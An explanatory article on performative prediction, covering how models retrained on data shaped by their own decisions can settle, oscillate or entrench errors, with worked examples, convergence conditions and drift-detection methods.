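# Automatic retraining on data shaped by the model's own decisions: when it settles, oscillates or entrenches errors, and how to oversee it

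## How a model's decisions get into the data used to correct it

A predictive model is a formula, fitted to past records, that estimates something not yet known about a new case, such as whether a loan applicant will repay, whether a patient will be back in hospital within weeks, or how long a viewer will watch a video. Once the model is in use, its estimates tend to get worse as the world changes. Many organisations therefore build a *correction loop*, a system that monitors the model, decides when it needs repair, adjusts it or *retrains* it (fits it again on newer data), and releases the new version, with little or no human action.

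The data that should correct a model are partly a product of the model's own decisions. A lender finds out whether people repay only by lending to them, and it lends to those the model scored well. A video platform records what people watch, and people tend to watch what the platform shows them. *Performative prediction* is the theory of predictions that change the data later used to judge them and retrain the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, and the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", carries out an act instead of describing one.

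### Monitor, trigger, repair, release

Current engineering guidance describes largely the same system, in which a monitoring component checks the live model for signs of trouble. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, an entry in a catalogue of machine-learning practices, recommends flagging low-confidence predictions, inputs outside the expected range, errors found once the true outcomes are known, and corrections from users. *MLPERF06-BP04 Monitor, detect, and handle model performance degradation*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, adds measures of bias across groups.

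Google Cloud's *MLOps* lists five triggers that can then start the repair: a person's request, a fixed schedule, the arrival of new data, a noticeable drop in performance, and a significant change in the distribution of the data. The pipeline checks the incoming records before retraining and stops for people to investigate if columns are missing or hold unexpected values. It continues if only the distribution of values has changed. Before release, it compares the new model with the current one on a test set, checks that the new model performs consistently across segments such as regions, and tries it on live traffic before switching over fully. It also keeps a pointer to the previous version so that engineers or the pipeline itself can roll back.

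Teams automate retraining partly because the manual alternative is slow. In the manual process that Google Cloud describes, a team releases a new version only a couple of times a year and doesn't actively track how the model performs in between. SE-ML warns that without an automated loop, drift continues until someone steps in, "often too late to prevent degradation". AWS lists relying only on periodic manual checks as an anti-pattern, and advises teams to build a pipeline that retrains when performance falls. This is advice from practitioners and should be weighed as such. SE-ML's catalogue, *Engineering best practices for Machine Learning*, draws on engineering teams and on academic and grey literature, and does not rank this practice.

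Some designs leave the release decision to a person. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes AI agents that diagnose pipeline faults and propose repairs. In one worked example, an agent finds that a promotional campaign has shifted two behavioural inputs, sees in its log that retraining fixed a similar episode, and proposes retraining again. An on-call engineer must approve the retraining, and a person makes the final decision to release. The paper argues for this division of labour over full autonomy, at least with current agents.

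Standard triggers start a retraining run when the data shifts, whether the world changed or the model's own decisions caused the shift. Retraining on fresh data is sensible if the world changed, but if the model caused the shift, the new model will shift the data again, and the next run will start from there. AWS warns elsewhere about models that change the environment they were built for, with recommendation systems as its example, but the warning is separate from the trigger rules, so someone has to apply it to them.

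### What drifted, and what made it drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the data a model handles. It can occur in the inputs, as when a hospital's patients get older but a given set of symptoms still means the same thing. It can also occur in the relation between inputs and outcomes, for example if a financial crisis makes borrowers with unchanged records default more often. AWS calls the first data drift and the second concept drift, though many authors use "concept drift" for both.

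Drift can also be classified by its cause. *Model-caused drift* comes from acting on the model's predictions, while *outside drift* would have happened without the model. Other names for the pair include endogenous and exogenous shift and, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), performative and intrinsic drift. Either cause can change the inputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples. An ageing population causes outside drift. A triage model that alters when and where patients arrive causes drift in the inputs. A model that predicts readmission, and so prompts follow-up care that prevents it, changes the relation between a patient's record and what happens next.

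In real systems, the data usually changes both in response to the model and for outside reasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent each round's data as a blend of two parts. One share responds to the deployed model, and the rest, the *outside share*, comes from a process that the model does not affect but that may also be changing. A drift alarm measures the blend, so separating the two parts takes extra work, which is hard to begin without some idea of how the model's decisions could have entered the data.

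### Six ways back into the data

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the most useful classification of those paths. It describes automated decision-making as a chain of stages. A person from the population enters the process. The person has some real quality that matters to the decision, such as the ability to repay a loan. The organisation records features that stand in for that quality (a credit score) and later an outcome (repaid or not). A model fitted to earlier features and outcomes turns the new features into a prediction, and a rule, usually a threshold, turns the prediction into a decision. The decision can then affect any of these stages except the prediction step itself, which gives five routes. Two of these routes have a variant in which the people concerned behave strategically. Pagan and colleagues checked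 the scheme against 24 papers, so it covers what those papers describe and may need extending for other systems.

They also simulated each route on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend. The platform shows the item prominently to any user whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, adds a record of who clicks to its data, and retrains. In most of the runs, real interest averages 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2.

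*Sampling feedback* changes who appears in the data. If a speech assistant works badly for non-native speakers, they may stop using it. The next round of recordings then contains fewer of their voices, and the next model may serve them even worse. This is a representation error, because the data no longer resemble the population. In the simulation, users who didn't get the recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to each group's presence on the platform. Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 within 10,000 steps and stayed there.

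With *individual feedback*, the model's decisions change the person. The data may then be accurate, but what they record is partly the result of earlier decisions, which Pagan and colleagues class as historical bias. Good evidence that this can happen comes from a deployed system. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. The study included nearly 5,000 users, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). Earlier experiments that switched the algorithm off on Meta's platforms had found no political effect, and the X study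 suggests a reason. The algorithm led people to follow new accounts, and the University of St.Gallen reports that they kept following them after it was switched off. The experiment covers only half of a loop, since nobody retrained a model on the changed users, but it shows a limit of rolling back to an earlier model, a standard safety measure, which would not undo the changes in users.

In *feature feedback*, a decision changes a person's record but not the person. A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score and one who defaults gets a lower one, and in both cases the score changed because a lender approved the loan. This typically causes measurement error, where the recorded feature stops tracking the quality it stands for, but it can also make records more accurate. In the simulation of feature feedback, both groups had the same real interest, but the platform's records understated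 group 2's by 0.2. Each recommendation produced a new, accurate observation, and after 50,000 steps the understatement had almost disappeared. Cutting every feedback route in a system will therefore probably remove some that were beneficial.

In what Pagan and colleagues call *model feedback*, a model's decisions determine which cases enter the training data. This usually takes the form of *selective labels*, where outcomes are recorded only for the cases the model chose. A lender observes repayment only on approved loans, and police record crime mostly where they patrol. Human choices have the same effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge's earlier decisions hide the outcomes that a risk score should predict, because a person in detention cannot miss a court date. The missing outcomes distort testing as well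 as training. The same paper cites research in which evaluating lending models on approved applicants systematically misstated the models' accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. A release check that compares the old and new models on such data has the same problem.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if decisions change nobody's behaviour. Its example can be restated in terms of lending. Suppose that every applicant would repay, that nine in ten are of one type and one in ten of another, and that the model has a single adjustable weight that can favour the smaller type or neither. With complete records, retraining sets the weight to zero and the lender accepts everyone. But a lender that starts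 with a slight preference for the smaller type accepts only that type and records only repayments, and retraining then raises the weight to its maximum. The lender keeps rejecting nine-tenths of its good customers, and later data doesn't reveal the error because it includes only the applicants the lender accepted.

In Pagan and colleagues' simulation of this route, the model soon became accurate for group 1. It remained inaccurate for group 2 for a long time, but its error there eventually approached zero. Noise in the recorded features occasionally pushed a member of group 2 over the threshold, and these accidental recommendations supplied the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues' example has no such noise, and its model never recovers.

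*Outcome feedback* happens later, when a decision changes the outcome the model was predicting. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because the model predicts high risk, the higher rate makes default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the bank could partly deal with this by predicting default at a given interest rate. Without a step like this, the model's data record the effect of its own decisions as if it were a fact about the borrower.

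In their simulation, Pagan and colleagues assumed that recommending the item raised a user's chance of clicking by 20% and that withholding it lowered the chance by 20%. They started with an unbiased model. After roughly 10,000 steps, its errors had settled at about +0.2 for group 1 and −0.2 for group 2, so it overstated the interest of the keener group and understated that of the other. These errors are measured against users' real interest. The model's predictions of clicks had improved throughout, because retraining fitted it to what people did after its recommendations had influenced them. A monitor that compared predictions with clicks would therefore have shown a healthy system. Pagan and colleagues could measure the error only because they had set each user's real interest themselves, and real platforms have no record of it. The size of the error follows from the assumed 20%, so it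 is not an estimate for any actual recommender.

People who know how a system decides may also adapt to it. Pagan and colleagues call this "adversarial" feedback, but *strategic response* is a better name because it need not involve bad faith. A correction loop should treat its two forms differently. A student who studies harder because a college has published its entry rules has really changed. A loan applicant who opens several credit lines to improve a score has changed only the record, which makes the score less informative. Pagan and colleagues admit that the two forms are often hard to tell apart and that many papers blur them. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge because a high-risk label brings extra follow-up care.

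### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

A prediction is *self-fulfilling* when acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and *self-defeating* when acting on it makes that outcome less likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) contrasts recommendations, which users click because the model ranks them highly, with traffic forecasts, which send drivers onto the recommended road until it jams. One hospital can have both kinds of prediction. Fybish and Susnjak compare the readmission score, which prompts the care that prevents readmission, with a mortality score, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient, who then dies as predicted.

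Neither direction is good or bad in itself. A school district that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate, and then helps them, wants its predictions to turn out wrong. But pupils who graduate because of that help look like prediction errors in the next training set, and retraining that doesn't account for the help may "correct" a model that was working.

### Tracing the routes in a particular system

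A model's decisions usually affect its data through several routes at once, and all of them can occur in lending. The table lists the questions with a lender's answers and leaves the last column blank for the reader's own system.

| Route | Question to ask | Error to look for | A lender's answer | Your system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Do decisions change who turns up next time? | Some groups fade from the data | Yes: people who expect refusal stop applying | |
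| Individual | Do decisions change the people themselves? | Past treatment appears as a real difference between people | Yes: getting or not getting a loan alters someone's finances | |
| Feature | Do decisions change the recorded inputs? | Inputs stop tracking what they stand for | Yes: repayment raises the credit score, default lowers it | |
| Model | Do decisions settle which cases have a known outcome? | Training and tests cover only the chosen cases | Yes: repayment is visible only on approved loans | |
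| Outcome | Do decisions change the outcome before anyone records it? | The model predicts its own effects | Yes: a higher interest rate makes default likelier | |
| Strategic response | Can people change their behaviour or records to get a better decision? | Old patterns in the inputs stop holding | Yes: applicants open extra credit lines | |

It is useful to check every route by which a model could affect its data, even when the answer seems obvious. A house-price model can influence the sale prices used to retrain it if sellers consult it before naming a price. Lee and Zrnic give home-price forecasts as an example of predictions that affect the prices people end up paying. An exercise in *生产型机器学习系统* ("Production ML systems"), a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, treats a house-price model as not open to feedback because owners cannot quickly change a home's size, location or number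 of bedrooms in response to a forecast. That reasoning rules out feedback through the home's features, but not through its sale price.

Other systems in the exercise are free of feedback because no path leads from their output to the later data. An election forecast published only after the polls close cannot influence a vote, and a model that detects smiles has no effect on the stock photographs in its next training set. The person doing the tracing should be able to explain why the path is missing.

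A model's decisions can also affect its own data through someone else's model. In another of Google's examples, a faulty trading model buys a stock and drives up its price. A second model, which uses the price as an input, makes a wrong prediction and trades on it, and those trades can in turn affect the first model. AWS considers loops across models less common than loops within one. They are also easier to miss, because each team can correctly report that its model doesn't directly affect its own data.

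### How a loop can behave over time

When a model's decisions affect the data used to retrain it, the resulting loop can behave in several ways. It *settles* when each new version differs less from the last, until retraining returns the same model, called a *stable point*. It *oscillates* when successive corrections move the model back and forth. It *runs away* when each round pushes the predictions and the data further in the same direction. *Entrenchment* occurs when the loop settles on a wrong or unequal result that further retraining confirms instead of correcting.

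Google's exercise includes an example of oscillation, in which a model forecasts traffic near a beach using the size of the crowd as an input. A forecast of heavy traffic keeps people at home, the smaller crowd produces a forecast of light traffic, and that brings people back. The exercise also includes an example that pushes in one direction, a university ranking that rewards selectivity. A high rank attracts more applicants, the university turns more of them away, and its rank rises again.

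Pagan and colleagues caution against assuming that self-fulfilling predictions always produce runaway feedback and self-defeating ones always settle. Reinforcing feedback can level off when some part of the system reaches a limit, and balancing feedback does not always settle, as the beach traffic example shows. The outcome also depends on the strength of the feedback, and working out whether a given loop will settle takes some mathematics.

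Engineers usually hope that retraining will settle, and on a dashboard settling looks like success because the alarms stop and each new version scores about the same as the last. The lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' example would see the same thing. All the loans it made were repaid, but it was rejecting nine in ten good applicants.

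## Working out whether repeated retraining will settle

Whether retraining settles depends mostly on how far, and in which direction, a prediction moves the outcome it is about. Hardt gives a rule for a case simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes people will watch a video. Average watch time has two parts. The *signal* (s) is the part that does not depend on the model, such as time due to the video's quality. The rest comes from the model, because the platform displays a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time. *Feedback strength* (b) is the number of minutes by which average watch time rises when the deployed prediction rises by one minute. It is positive if predictions are self-fulfilling and negative if they are self-defeating.

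While a model is in use, then, people watch for s + b × current prediction minutes on average. Retraining fits the next model to that average:

next prediction = (s + b × current prediction) / (1 + d)

The term d is a *regularization penalty*, which engineers add to the training objective to discourage large predictions. With no penalty, d is 0 and the next model predicts the average watch time under the current model. The table below assumes a signal of 2 minutes and a first model that predicts 0.

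| Feedback (b) | Penalty (d) | Successive predictions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 | Settles at 4 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0, 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 | Swings in towards 1.33 |
| −1 | 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | Alternates for ever |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0, 2, 4.4, 7.28, 10.74 | Runs away |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0, 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 | Settles at 2.5 |

The stable point is s / (1 + d − b), and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by b / (1 + d). Unless retraining starts at the stable point, it therefore settles only if b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. With b at 0.5, the distance to 4 halves every round. If b is negative, the predictions alternate above and below the stable point.

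A settled prediction can contain a lot of feedback. With b at 0.5, the model ends up predicting 4 minutes and people watch for 4 minutes, but only 2 of those minutes come from the video itself.

A stable point can also exist without retraining ever reaching it. When b is −1, a prediction of 1 minute would come true, but a loop that starts at 0 keeps jumping from one side of it to the other. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the question of existence to economists in the 1950s. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that if an outcome responds continuously to a published forecast and stays within a fixed range, at least one forecast will come true after publication. Retraining may still not find that forecast. With b at 1.2 and no penalty, the stable point is −10 minutes, an impossible watch time, and retraining moves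 away from it. In practice the predictions would hit a ceiling, such as the length of the video, where the straight-line rule stops applying.

Hardt proves that the rule also covers yes-or-no outcomes, if the model predicts log-odds (a rescaled probability) and feedback has a linear effect on the log-odds. The signal and the feedback may change over time. As long as b stays within its limits by a fixed margin, the effect of the starting point fades and the loop follows the changes. The mix of cases may also change with every release, provided that no type of case disappears from the data. The lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' study doesn't meet this condition, since nine-tenths of its applicants never appear in its repayment records.

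### The penalty as a brake

Engineers normally use regularization to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. In a feedback loop, it also weakens each prediction's influence on the next, because the penalty divides the whole new prediction by 1 + d, including the part that came from the previous prediction. With b at 1.2 and d at 1, an extra predicted minute still adds 1.2 minutes of watch time, but it adds only 0.6 minutes to the next prediction. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty makes retraining settle however strong the feedback is. Setting d = 2b is enough for any positive b.

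The brake distorts the level of the predictions. Suppose two videos have signals of 2 and 4 minutes, with b still at 1.2 and d at 1. The predictions settle at 2.5 and 5 minutes, which is more than the signals but only half the 5 and 10 minutes that people actually watch. The second prediction is still twice the first, so the ranking is right. This is what Hardt means by recovering the *direction* of the signal but not its level. Even the ranking depends on b being the same for every video. If feedback is stronger for some items or groups of people, the order can change, which matters for automatic bias correction.

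An automated pipeline could easily weaken or remove this penalty by mistake, because many pipelines choose the penalty by testing several values on recent data. In the example, a candidate model with no penalty would predict 5 minutes for the first video, which matches what people currently watch, and would clearly beat the deployed model, which predicts 2.5. The pipeline would deploy the candidate, and the predictions would start to diverge. Pipelines should therefore not automatically tune a penalty that is there to control feedback.

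Setting d equal to b would bring the predictions to the signal itself, 2 and 4 minutes, but that requires knowing b. If only the ranking matters, Hardt suggests rescaling all the predictions to the same overall size after each retraining. This works for any positive b, from almost any starting point, but it can be slow. Hardt gives the example of clicks that are 90% due to display position and 10% due to quality, and says that retraining will "settle on item quality eventually". By his formula, the error in direction shrinks by at least a tenth each round, so cutting it to a hundredth could take 44 rounds, or nearly four years of monthly retraining.

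### A general condition for settling

Most models have many parameters, and their data can change in ways that a single number b does not capture. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, handles this with a *distribution map*, which pairs every possible model with the data that would result from deploying it. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average *loss* (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) on the data from the current model. A stable point is a model that already has the lowest average loss on the data that results from deploying it.

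Their condition for settling uses three quantities:

- *Sensitivity* (ε) is an upper limit on how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance. If one pictures each distribution as a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far.
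- *Strong convexity* (γ) is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards. A loss shaped like a steep bowl has one clear lowest point, and a small disturbance barely shifts it. In a nearly flat dish the same disturbance can move the lowest point a long way.
- *Smoothness* (β) is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move by one unit.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point and retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

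Suppose two models differ by one unit. Deploying one instead of the other moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Retraining picks the model where this slope is zero. Because the slope changes by at least γ for each unit of distance between models, a change of εβ moves the zero point by at most εβ/γ. The two retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ apart. If this number is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so repeated retraining converges to a single model.

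Hardt's rule fits this pattern. For squared error with a penalty d, γ is 2(1 + d), β is 2 and ε is the size of b, so the condition requires the size of b to be less than 1 + d. The penalty raises this limit by making the bowl steeper.

Retraining that meets the condition can still take years to settle. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the shrinking factor approaches 1. At a factor of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to the stable point about a thousandfold. At 0.95, the same reduction takes about 135 rounds, or more than eleven years of monthly retraining.

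### What happens when an assumption fails

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. Their examples are artificial, but each has a practical counterpart.

Suppose first that the data change abruptly, not gradually, as the predictions change. The model is a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. A model that predicts 1 produces outcomes of 0, so retraining gives a model that predicts 0. That model produces outcomes of 1, so the next retraining gives a model that predicts 1 again. The predictions alternate forever, and no stable point exists. A system could behave like this if a single forecast crossing a threshold triggers one large action, such as closing a road.

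If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining may never settle, even when feedback is very weak. In the second example, the loss is a straight line, so its lowest point is always at one end of the allowed range, and the data determine only which end. A stable point exists at 0, but a model that starts at 0.01 moves to −1 when retrained, then to 1, then back to −1, however small ε is. Perdomo and colleagues proved that adding a suitable penalty for moving away from the starting model makes retraining settle, provided ε is below 1 and the range of models is limited. When ε is small, the resulting model's loss is close to the best achievable.

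The smoothness condition excludes losses with a sharp corner, where a slight change in the data can reverse the slope. With one such loss and ε at 0.1, retraining alternates between 2 and −5 forever. The paper's example where only the last condition fails, so that ε is at least γ/β, is Hardt's rule with a signal of 1 and no penalty. It has no stable point when feedback is exactly 1 and diverges when feedback is stronger.

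These examples show that the condition cannot be relaxed for all systems, but a particular system may still settle without meeting it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records and invented rules for how applicants react. Applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, including the number of open credit lines, to look less risky to the latest model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. With the penalty they used, γ/β was at most about 0.027, so only one of the values of ε they tried, 0.01, met the condition. When they updated the model gradually instead, none of the values met the condition proved for that method, but the model still settled when ε was small. Failing to meet the condition is a reason to investigate a loop, but it doesn't show that the loop is unstable.

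The sensitivity condition is cautious partly because it ignores direction. Sensitivity measures how far the data move but not which way, so it has the same value for feedback of 0.9 and −0.9, although retraining moves gradually towards its stable point in the first case and swings around it in the second. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier work on convergence relied on this condition.

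### Settling on a model that is not the best

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data its deployment produces, but another model might produce different data and have a lower loss on those. The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data its own deployment produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin.

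Before each toss, the model receives a feature x, which is either 1 or −1. It predicts that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θx, where θ is its only parameter. The actual chance is 0.5 + μx + εθx, where μ is the real effect of the feature and εθx is the effect of the prediction, so a prediction further from 0.5 moves the actual chance further in the same direction. Without feedback, the right value of θ is μ. With feedback, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). The table gives these values for μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

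| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when x = 1 | Actual chance once deployed | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without feedback | 0.1 | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The stable model is the only one whose predictions match what happens after deployment, but it overstates the real effect of the feature by a quarter. The optimal model has the lowest error, even though it overstates the effect by two-thirds and its predictions don't match the outcomes it helps to produce. Overstating the effect lowers its error by making the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

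A model can reduce its loss by fitting the current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by making the data easier to predict, which they call *steering*. People may object to being steered. A recommender, for example, could lower its error by narrowing its users' tastes. The lowest possible loss is therefore a doubtful target for a system that acts on people, and its operator needs to decide separately which effects on them are acceptable.

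Ordinary retraining is not designed to find the optimal model, though it may end up close to it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data record moves by one unit. The result assumes strong convexity, a limit on sensitivity and a finite L. The bound can be loose, as in the coin example, where with θ anywhere between 0 and 1 it allows a gap of 0.4 while the true gap is about 0.04.

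The bound can also be too weak to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs an example in which the stable model has the highest loss of all the available models when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, the upper half of the range in which retraining is certain to settle. The example is consistent with the bound, which allows a very large gap when L is large, and L often grows with the range of models allowed. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) concludes that retraining is not, in general, a reliable way to find optimal models.

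One clear practical advantage of stability is that an operator can check for it. In the test Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the operator collects data while the model is in use, fits the best model to those data, and sees whether it does better than the deployed one. If it doesn't, the deployed model is stable. No similar test exists for optimality, because data collected under one model generally do not show how another would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

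### Smaller steps and limited data

The discussion so far assumes that each retraining finds the best model for the latest data. Many systems instead update the current model by a *gradient step*, a small move in the direction that reduces the loss. Perdomo and colleagues proved that gradient steps also settle, under a stricter condition than for full retraining. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report later work that extended the guarantee to the same range as for full retraining, ε below γ/β. The guarantee holds even when each update uses a single new record, provided that the steps shrink over time at a suitable rate.

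Small steps can stop oscillation but not runaway feedback, a difference that appears in Hardt's rule but not in these general conditions. In the case that alternated between 2 and 0, where b is −1, moving only halfway to the retrained model takes the first step from 0 to 1, which is the stable point, and the model stays there. With b at 1.2, the same half steps give predictions of 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.31, which keep growing, though more slowly than with full steps. Hardt's result for gradient steps agrees. With small enough steps, b must be less than 1 + d for the model to settle, but it can be as negative as one likes. An operator whose model swings back and forth can try smaller updates, while one whose predictions keep climbing needs a penalty, a rescaling or weaker feedback.

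Operators also have to choose whether to deploy every small update or to collect more data under the current model and refine the update before releasing it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, deploying every update works well when feedback is weak, but waiting converges faster when feedback is stronger. Waiting needs fewer releases but more data in total.

Real training sets are samples, and chance variation in each sample affects the next model, which affects the next sample. Perdomo and colleagues proved that full retraining still gets close to the stable point and stays there if ε is below γ/(2β), half the earlier limit, and each round supplies enough data. The amount of data their proof requires grows very fast with the number of variables. In the credit simulation, which has ten features and one outcome, halving the permitted distance from the stable point multiplies the required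 sample by about 2,000. Real systems may well need far less, but the guarantee has little practical use for data with many variables.

Because of sampling noise, the model may also keep changing indefinitely in a healthy loop. Hardt shows that with a fixed gradient step size, the model ends up moving about within some distance of the stable point, and his upper limit on that distance is lower for smaller steps and less noisy outcomes. An alarm that fires whenever two versions differ will therefore go off even in a loop that has settled. A better check is whether the changes are shrinking, growing or regularly reversing direction.

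### Keeping earlier data

Standard retraining in this theory uses only data from the latest model. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked whether older data would help. They first proved that the convergence rate of Perdomo and colleagues is the best possible for retraining on the latest data alone. For some systems, each round leaves the distance to the stable point at no less than εβ/γ times its previous value. Improving on that rate would require further assumptions or a different method.

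They then trained each model on an equal mixture of the last two datasets. Under related assumptions, retraining with this mixture provably settles when the level of feedback is below about 1.155, rather than below 1. They also found that, under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, no weighting of past datasets can guarantee a shrinking factor lower than half of εβ/γ.

Khorsandi and colleagues simulated a credit market in which rejected applicants replaced some of their features with values drawn from the population. They measured how much a model's loss changed when the applicants reacted to it. Using two datasets instead of one cut this change nearly in half in the early rounds, and some benefit remained after 50 rounds. Longer histories helped further, but by less and less, while memory use and the time per round grew in proportion to the length of the history.

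Hardt's rule shows that whether old data help depends on the direction of the feedback. If b is −1 and each model learns from the last two datasets, the predictions run 0, 2, 1, 0.5, 1.25, 1.13 and close in on 1, instead of alternating for ever as they do when each model learns from only the latest dataset. The older data dampen the overreaction. If b is 0.5, there is no overreaction to dampen, so averaging only slows the approach. In the long run, each round removes about 36% of the remaining distance instead of 50%. If b is 1 or more, averaging past data cannot stop the predictions from diverging.

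Training on all past data can make a loop settle much more slowly. Hardt analyses a language model that trains partly on its own output, a case of positive feedback. Suppose a tenth of each round's new data comes from outside. If the model trains only on the newest data, it halves its distance from the outside source in seven rounds. If it trains on all accumulated data, this takes on the order of a thousand rounds. A pipeline that never discards data may therefore appear to have settled when it is still moving slowly.

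### Neural networks

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not cover most neural networks, because the networks' loss is not strongly convex (shaped like a single bowl) in their parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the theory by Mofakhami and others that states the conditions in terms of predictions instead. People usually respond to a network's predictions, and two networks with very different parameters can make the same ones. The new conditions are easier to satisfy, since a loss such as squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't in the parameters.

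Khorsandi and colleagues improved that result by showing that retraining settles if M√ε/γ is below 1, where M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. Here ε is defined using a different measure of distance between datasets, the chi-squared divergence. This becomes infinite if one model produces cases that could never occur under another, so the guarantee does not cover a lender that completely excludes some types of applicant. The proof also assumes that training finds the best model in a convex set of functions, one where a blend of any two allowed models is also allowed. A real network of fixed size does not strictly satisfy this, and its training rarely finds the exact best model.

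For non-convex losses, Kehrenberg and colleagues report a weaker guarantee that training can reach a model for which the slope of the loss, on the data that model produces, is close to zero. Small updates then barely change the model, but retraining from scratch might still produce a quite different one. For a neural network in a loop, these theorems are more useful for deciding what to test than for justifying running it unattended.

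### What an operator can know

Most of the quantities in this theory fall well short of being things an operator can look up.

| Quantity | Can the operator know it? |
|---|---|
| Penalty, step size, how much old data to keep | Yes, the operator chooses them |
| Strong convexity (γ) | Often a lower limit, since a penalty on a convex loss guarantees some curvature |
| Smoothness (β) and the loss limit (L) | Only by assuming a range for the data that future models will produce |
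| Whether the deployed model is stable | Yes, approximately, by refitting on data collected while it is in use |
| Sensitivity (ε) | No, except in a simulation |
| Whether the deployed model is optimal | No, without knowing how other models would change the data |
| Signal (s) and feedback strength (b) | By estimation, under assumptions |

Sensitivity is the hardest to determine because the limit must hold for every pair of possible models, including ones nobody will deploy. Perdomo and colleagues knew ε in their credit simulation only because they wrote the rule for how applicants reacted. They set γ through the penalty and calculated β from the models that appeared during each run, which an operator could not do in advance. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map. Collecting one would mean deploying many models and waiting for people to respond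 to each, which could be expensive or unethical.

The basic theory also assumes that people finish reacting before the next retraining, and that the same model always produces the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may adjust to a new navigation model within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new lending model. A lender that retrains every month would be training on data from people still adjusting to several earlier versions. In some extensions of the theory, new data also depend on recent data, and retraining still settles if the model and the recent data both influence the new data weakly enough. But these extensions add another unknown, how quickly people respond.

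Feedback strength is easier to find than sensitivity because it describes what happens around the models actually in use. If s and b stay constant, you can calculate b from the changes between three successive versions. If the world is changing too, the result may reflect outside drift rather than feedback.

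## Measuring the feedback and separating it from changes in the world

Standard drift alarms do not distinguish drift caused by the model from drift caused by outside changes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) traces this to the usual definition of drift, which covers any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, regardless of which part of the underlying process changed. In Barboza's simulated data streams, drifts with different causes produced different patterns, so the data can offer clues about the cause. But operators will usually need to run an experiment to measure how much of the drift the model caused.

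### What drift detectors test

Many detectors use only the inputs. Williams, Sinha and colleagues applied three of them to hospital data in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026). The *population stability index* sorts the values of one feature into bins and measures how much the share of cases in each bin has changed. A *domain classifier* is a second model trained to tell old records from new ones, and the better it does, the more the data have changed. The third method compresses each record using the correlations in the old data and measures how much information is lost. The loss grows when features stop varying together as they used to. Because none of these methods uses outcomes, they can detect a large shift even when the predictions are as good as before.

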